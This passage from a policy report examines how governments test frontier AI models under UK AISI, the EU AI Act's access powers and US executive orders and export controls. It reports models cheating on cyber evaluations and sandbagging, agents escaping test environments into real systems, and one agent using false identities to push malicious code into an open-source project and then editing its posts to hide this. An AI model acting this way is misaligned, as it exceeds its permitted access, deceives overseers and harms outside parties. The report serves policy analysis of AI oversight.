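Test results can go out of date because developers keep changing their models. UK AISI's April report on Mythos Preview described the version it had tested, but a stronger one existed within about a month. Changes are harder to see after release. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a model's public name can stay the same while the company changes its weights, instructions, filters or settings. They made 69,600 observations of six models over two months, checking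 the most detailed version label available, an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' responses. None of the models stayed stable enough for an outsider to be sure which configuration was answering, including those that OpenAI offers as fixed, dated versions. To keep relying on its result, a government needs a way to confirm that customers are getting the system it tested.

Successes need checking too, which means reading the record of what the model did. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag doesn't prove that the model broke in by the intended route. The router error in Zero Energy had a similar effect, though the models still had a lot of work to do after it. Once testers confirm a genuine success, they know that the model has the ability under those conditions, even if it later fails. A failure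 leaves open whether a better tool, a bigger budget, a more skilled user or another version would have changed the outcome.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and it could have made the 29.2 per cent figure too high or too low. Astra might have attacked because it treated the scenario as harmless, or held back because it treated the scenario as possibly monitored.

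### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluation can itself do damage. The incident that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 began in July, when the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

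In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

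Several choices by the testers contributed. Besides disabling filters, they had given the agents internet access to download tools. They had specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but, as OpenAI emphasised in its account, had not explained what internet use was allowed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it appear that no legitimate solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. The activity started on 25 July, and nobody noticed until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. The institute then stopped everything within an hour.

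UK AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun to introduce monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which made the test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access. The new precautions may therefore lower some scores.

Developers have had the same trouble with their own tests. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations after someone mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Keeping governments out of testing would therefore not remove the danger, but compulsory submission would add to it, because more organisations would be running the most capable models with their safeguards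 off.

A legal requirement to submit models would also change who decides whether a tester is careful enough. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, according to CyberScoop. A company that submits models voluntarily can insist on better containment before it hands over the next one. If submission were mandatory, the law would have to set the containment standard and apply it to the government's own laboratory.

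### Does a passed test mislead?

The public may take a clean result to mean that a model is safe. A company could announce that government experts had found nothing alarming in its model, and few customers would ask how many attempts the experts had made or how many tokens they had allowed. Hatheway (2026) discusses the review that the White House was considering in May in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help to design the process used to judge them. A company could still cite such a review as proof that its model was safe.

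Defenders of testing can reply that governments can repeat tests as earlier results go out of date. In April 2026, UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It built a harder test, and by December it had evidence that newer models could defeat stronger protections.

The other part of the reply is to ask for an argument along with the score. UK AISI uses the term "safety case" for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and in 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A good safety case of this kind would explain why a model that fails the test would also fail in the real world. The developer might claim that the test was easier than a real attack, that the testers tried at least as hard as a criminal would, and that they tested the version on sale. A reviewer could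 then challenge each claim. After Zero Energy, a general claim of inability is no longer credible for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the developer would have to rely on the model's safeguards instead. UK AISI's testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system in its December 2025 report, so a believable case would need to show how much time and skill an attacker needs and how quickly the company would notice.

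This answers much of the objection, but only if officials publish a test's limits as prominently as its result. It helps less with failures that nobody has thought to look for. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the supply-chain test, and it called detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent, unsolved problem. Repeating a set of tests won't reveal a kind of failure that all of them miss, and both the writer and the reader of a safety case can overlook the same gap.

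But government tests should be compared with what the public would otherwise have, which is mostly the developer's own account. CAISI's tests made DeepSeek's model look six months older than the company's figures did, and UK AISI's tests made Astra look less obedient than OpenAI's own tests did. In both cases, outside testing removed some false assurance. Governments can keep that benefit and avoid most of the danger if they treat bad results as a reason to act but don't treat good ones as certification.

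Open-weight models leave less time to correct a mistake. A company can add filters to a hosted model if a later test finds a problem, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

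## How does the EU AI Act give regulators access to models?

The EU AI Act goes further than the American state laws. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a company that refuses. The Commission must request access to a specific model and give its reasons. Developers don't have to submit each leading model for testing.

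### From paperwork to fines

The rules apply to "providers", the companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have stricter duties. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

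Regulators would normally start a case with documents. Article 53 requires every provider to document certain information about its model and give it to the authorities and to businesses that build on the model. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

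Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Unlike the American state laws, Article 55 makes testing compulsory, though providers run the tests themselves.

The AI Office can check a provider's work by requesting information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request can cover documentation and anything else needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

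The power to test the model itself comes from Article 92. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, but it can skip this step. The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the Act, gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient; or
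- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.

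The computer industry association CCIA Europe (2026) argued that the Commission should treat access to a model as a last resort. That fits the compliance ground, which applies only if the provider's paperwork is insufficient. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, so the AI Office could go straight to testing if it had reason to worry about a particular model. Under Article 92, the office "may" conduct evaluations but is not required to. No launch, compute threshold or date triggers one automatically, so a provider could comply with the Act for years without a government tester ever examining its models.

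If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to require the provider to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. A bad test result therefore leads to a model's removal from the market only if the Commission decides to act on it.

Article 101 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, far above the maximum per violation in the American state laws. A provider that ignores an information request or obstructs an evaluation faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying safety rules.

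Under Article 78, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted under the Act. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

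The regulation lets the Commission ask for every level of access to a model that the provider's own employees have. Its non-exhaustive list of possible access includes API access, internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may also be able to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model.

The Commission's requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the work. The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which matter when an evaluation involves thousands of long runs. It could also argue that a model's refusals are a constraint, and so require a version without them, but the regulation doesn't mention such versions. The regulation also doesn't specify where the testers must work, so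 a decision might leave the weights on the developer's servers or ask for a copy.

Each decision requiring access sets its own deadline, and the provider must comply "without undue delay" within it. A provider can request an extension before the deadline expires, and the Commission will consider whether granting it would harm the investigation. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for the evaluation itself.

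The regulation also has no clause on who pays. Presumably the Commission would pay the experts it hires, and the provider would pay for setting up access and running the model, since the provider must supply both. Running a large model could take a lot of computing, and the regulation offers no reimbursement.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. Normally it must first publish a call for expressions of interest, from which it can build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement rules. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

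Experts must also commit to maintaining confidentiality and appropriate security. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss them if they fail to protect confidential information. Article 78's data protection duties also apply to them.

Providers can object in writing to an expert who doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but they have no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" convincing. (The clause on dismissal refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, apparently because someone renumbered the article.)

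Most of the provider's other rights apply later, if the Commission moves towards a fine. The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let the provider see the documents cited. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider can see the rest of the file, largely unredacted, under confidentiality terms. These rights don't include a hearing before the provider has to give access to its model, though it can challenge Commission decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

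### What changed from the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft, so readers can see where the critics had some effect.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of access | Broad list, including weights and employee-level access | Same list, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
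| Time limit for access | Not among the required contents of a decision | Each decision must set one |
| Provider's logs of the testing | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
| Objections to experts | No formal route | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
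| Interim measures before proceedings | Allowed | Allowed |

Industry won procedural improvements but failed to limit how much the Commission can access. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to exclude weights and source code from that access. It argued that weights are a prime target for hostile states, that other regulators expect developers to guard them closely, and that governments with weaker legal protections would soon demand the same access. It also claimed that the AI Office could achieve its aims with supervised API access, joint testing or secure facilities controlled by the developer.

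The security concern is serious. The claim that API access would be enough is harder to accept, because querying alone can miss a lot. Uuk (2026) gives an example in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3, it warned that its setup couldn't reliably detect a model that was underperforming on purpose, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Secure facilities might satisfy both sides, and the final text doesn't prevent the Commission from using them.

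The two sides also disagreed about logging. Uuk supported disabling logs because a provider that watches the tests could adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe replied that providers need logs to detect intrusions and meet their own security duties, and BSA added that without them a provider can't check that officials used the access only for its stated purpose. The final text still lets the Commission have logging disabled where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This could delay detection if a model attacks outside systems during a test. UK AISI took three days to notice its agents' activity in July 2026, and a provider with logs might notice such activity sooner. BSA's alternative, a logging arrangement agreed in advance, seems better for evaluations that carry this risk.

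CCIA Europe's most serious legal objection was to interim measures. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can act urgently against a provider, including by keeping a model off the market, if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems (the products that companies build with models), and that an implementing regulation can't create a power the Act doesn't contain. The Commission kept the clause on interim measures. A provider subjected to them would probably make the same argument in court.

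Civil society groups didn't get everything they wanted either. The final text leaves out Uuk's requests for published summaries of evaluation findings, longer evaluations for riskier models and an explicit right to test models without their safeguards. Without the summaries, the public may learn little about an evaluation unless the Commission chooses to disclose it.

### Can the Commission demand a model before release?

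The Commission has no clear power to demand access to a model before it reaches the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly provides for this.

A model that its developer is still training or testing seems to fall outside the Commission's reach. The main obstacle is the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces. Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. Launching the model only in the United States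 wouldn't bring it within the Commission's reach, because "the market" here means the EU's.

There are also arguments that the Act applies to some models before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. The interim measures clause refers to "preventing" a model from being made available, which seems to cover action before a launch. A finished model that is awaiting launch, or that staff already use for ordinary work, is arguably no longer in research or development.

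None of these arguments establishes that the Commission can demand access before release. The duty to notify the Commission doesn't require a developer to hand over the model. In EU law, "making available" covers every supply of a product, not just the first, so the interim measures clause also makes sense for a model already on sale. The argument about finished models is the most plausible, but the Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, and a company that hasn't yet done so could reasonably contest the request. Until a court settles the question, the Commission can count on compelling access only from the day a model is released in the EU.

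The Act counts a commercial supply as making a model available whether or not the customer pays, so giving a model to even a few selected companies in the EU could bring it within the rules. The Act is much harder to apply to a model used only by its developer's staff, however widely they use it. It is therefore weakest on internal use, where the American state laws at least require regular summaries of the risks.

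### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap through documentation. The code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and signing doesn't exempt a company from evaluation under Article 92.

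Under the version published in July 2025, a signatory sends the AI Office two main documents about its most capable models. Its safety and security framework is due within five business days of the company confirming it. A model report, which describes the model, the risk assessment and the company's reasons for going ahead, is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. The company can deliver this report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Signatories also report serious incidents, with deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

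The AI Office can receive a detailed, unredacted report about a model on the day it launches, which is more than California gets. It doesn't receive the model itself, and the company can launch without the office's approval of the report.

The code also requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and still can't find anyone qualified. BSA points out that the code lets a company provide access through an API, on its own premises or in a secure hardware environment, and never requires it to hand over the weights. These evaluators work by arrangement with the developer, whereas the Commission chooses the experts in an Article 92 evaluation.

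In July 2026 the AI Office presented specialists from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring how qualified and independent external evaluators are. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risks and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The specialists broadly liked the proposal but questioned how it would score financial and management independence.

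The AI Office is also looking at embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, suggests that this access could cover models in internal use, training data and incident records. Embedded evaluators could therefore examine models before release, when the Commission's own power to do so is doubtful. For now the office is only collecting proposals and has yet to decide how long evaluators should stay, what they could publish and who would resolve disputes over access.

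### From Mythos to the first requests

In spring 2026 the Commission had no enforcement powers over these models. It met with Anthropic four or five times without getting to test Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say whether it had formally asked for access. UK AISI had already tested the model.

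OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer but hadn't decided whether the model should go to the AI Office, to the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or to another department. Regnier gave no details of how they would keep it secure. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA as well, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the new powers took effect in August.

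The powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. Officials said both companies had told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission described informal discussions with providers as "a first tool of choice" for checking compliance and said this wouldn't change in August.

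The first formal requests for information followed within weeks, though sources disagree on the date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, is also closer to the events.

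Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Others covered copyright and training data summaries, and went to companies that hadn't published adequate summaries. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Not every provider received a request, and Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

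In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during the companies' own tests. The exemption for research before release supports the companies. The Commission could answer that a provider's risk assessment has to cover the dangers of its own testing, or avoid the dispute by evaluating a model already on sale in the EU.

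According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked both companies for further information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three policy organisations and several researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move beyond information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

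The Commission has not announced any Article 92 evaluation. In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it will have grounds to demand access to the models. It could also open proceedings and impose a fine without testing a model.

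## How has the United States combined voluntary testing with compulsion?

Developers in the United States submit models to federal testers by agreement, and the country has no equivalent of the EU's Article 92. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic's two most capable models off the market, without publishing a test result to justify the action.

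Federal policy since 2023 has rested on five instruments, and three of them are voluntary.

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Does the government get the model? | Can it stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Yes | No, only reports | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| CAISI agreements | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | In use |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Yes, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No | Framework finished but unpublished |
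| Export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | No | In practice, yes | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
| September 2026 accord | No | No such commitment announced | No | First deadlines 31 December |

### From a reporting duty to agreements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department, including on the results of their red-team tests (attempts to make a model misbehave). It did not require them to submit the models themselves. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of taking office, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

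Voluntary testing remained in place. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five companies as every major American frontier lab, although Meta was not among them.

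The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI can test in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It describes the purpose as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements".

Companies can legally decline to take part. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, points out that participating companies can also withdraw at any time. CAISI's position is also insecure because Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, headed it for four days before the administration pushed him out. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon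 over the military use of its models.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump almost signed the order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing event after inviting leading AI executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main change between the two versions was the length of government access, which the signed order limits to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

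*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

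The order doesn't define a covered frontier model in any other way, such as by a compute threshold, a revenue test or a list of dangerous abilities, so a developer can't tell from the public text whether its model is covered. The order deals only with hacking, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though it gives the head of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a consulting role.

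Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered model. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

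The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public launch. If a developer used the whole period and then gave its partners a month's head start, the public would get the model about two months after the government did.

When critics say the order amounts to licensing, its supporters most often cite the clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and a separate clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so the order does not promise that the government will never block a model. Under another clause, the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for breaking the order's terms.

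*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, found no penalty for staying out of the framework. But it warned that companies that stayed out could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. The strength of this commercial pressure will depend on how much business a company does with the government.

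### A framework the public can't read

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been "complete by the deadline", but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then. If that is right, developers contributed less to the design than the order's wording suggests.

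The administration planned to show the framework's details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It still had not published them by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can read the June order, but they don't know the threshold for a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners or what happens after a worrying result.

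CAISI may also release less information. Administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass or to fall just short of the threshold, and a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners. Those rules matter commercially because a partner gets to use the best model before its competitors do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer that officials haven't briefed would have to decide whether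 to join the scheme without seeing its rules.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decisions. This would add time, but it would allow outside review while keeping the test questions secret.

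### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group of customers with some of those safeguards lifted.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by disabling the models for everyone. Both were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

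The letter gave no details of the security concern that prompted it. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Sexton, another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

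Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check its account.

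The government had also tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said that federal testers, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed. So the directive was neither a response to a failed government evaluation nor a penalty for refusing one.

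Just Security argues that Trump discarded tools designed to reveal the kind of risk he was now reacting to when he revoked Biden's order. The reporting duty probably wouldn't have helped much here. It would have given officials the results of Anthropic's own tests, but they had already tested the model themselves and still learned of the jailbreak from another company.

Just Security noted that the government at first published neither the order nor its legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports that might serve military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation is an awkward basis for the directive, because the directive covered citizens of every foreign country and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence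 uses the models made possible.

The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It seems the better fit because it isn't tied to particular countries in the same way. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence. It judged the government's authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". Anthropic complied and negotiated.

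Commerce required a licence to export the models but did not formally ban them. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export. Without a licence, a company with customers worldwide could sell little. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

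Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into coding tools or sales systems faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Some had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, so they may not have known which systems depended on it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every connection to the models and check whether foreign employees could reach them indirectly.

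Allied governments also lost access. Many had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". A week before the directive, a presidential memorandum had required American security agencies to ensure that no supplier could cut off an AI system their forces depended on.

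Commerce relaxed the controls on 26 June. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the technology again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

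Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company would also work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. These commitments do not identify a defect that Anthropic had repaired. Fable 5 came back with new guardrails and handed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But the administration never explained which change, if any, had made the model safe enough.

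### Did voluntary testing become licensing?

The Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". The administration had said it had no power to license models, but it then took one off the market and let it return after private talks. Cato argues this is worse than open licensing in some respects. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, is slow and can be political, but it works under powers that Congress defined, must give reasons and allows appeals. Anthropic had no public standard to meet and no set procedure for challenging the decision.

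Sexton, writing from the other side of politics, makes much the same complaint. He writes that the White House already has a standing veto over releases and has used it unevenly. GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in capability to Fable 5, faced no such order. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that it was, but an unexplained order against a company already in a dispute with the government was bound to raise the suspicion.

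Cato wants Congress to confine any review to significant risks and put clear checks on the officials who run it, while Third Way wants mandatory vetting before release and a ban on releasing models that fail. Both think tanks agree that a statute would be better than the present arrangement. Anthropic agrees too, and said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

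The government describes the episode as cooperation. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that officials had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". He said the aims were agreement across the government and American leadership in AI. The June order supports this account because it requires nobody to submit a model, though that also makes "approve" an odd word for Lutnick to use. And if officials honestly believed that a public model had a serious security hole, they could hardly have waited until August for a framework on how to respond.

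Cato goes too far when it infers from Anthropic's case that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, since Anthropic had taken the tests. The case shows that a company can cooperate and still lose its product overnight. That weakens one of the main incentives to volunteer, because a developer gains less from an early review if other officials can ignore it.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence of informal control. In the same month, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI was free to refuse, but doing so would have been a considerable risk because it had just seen a rival lose its best model.

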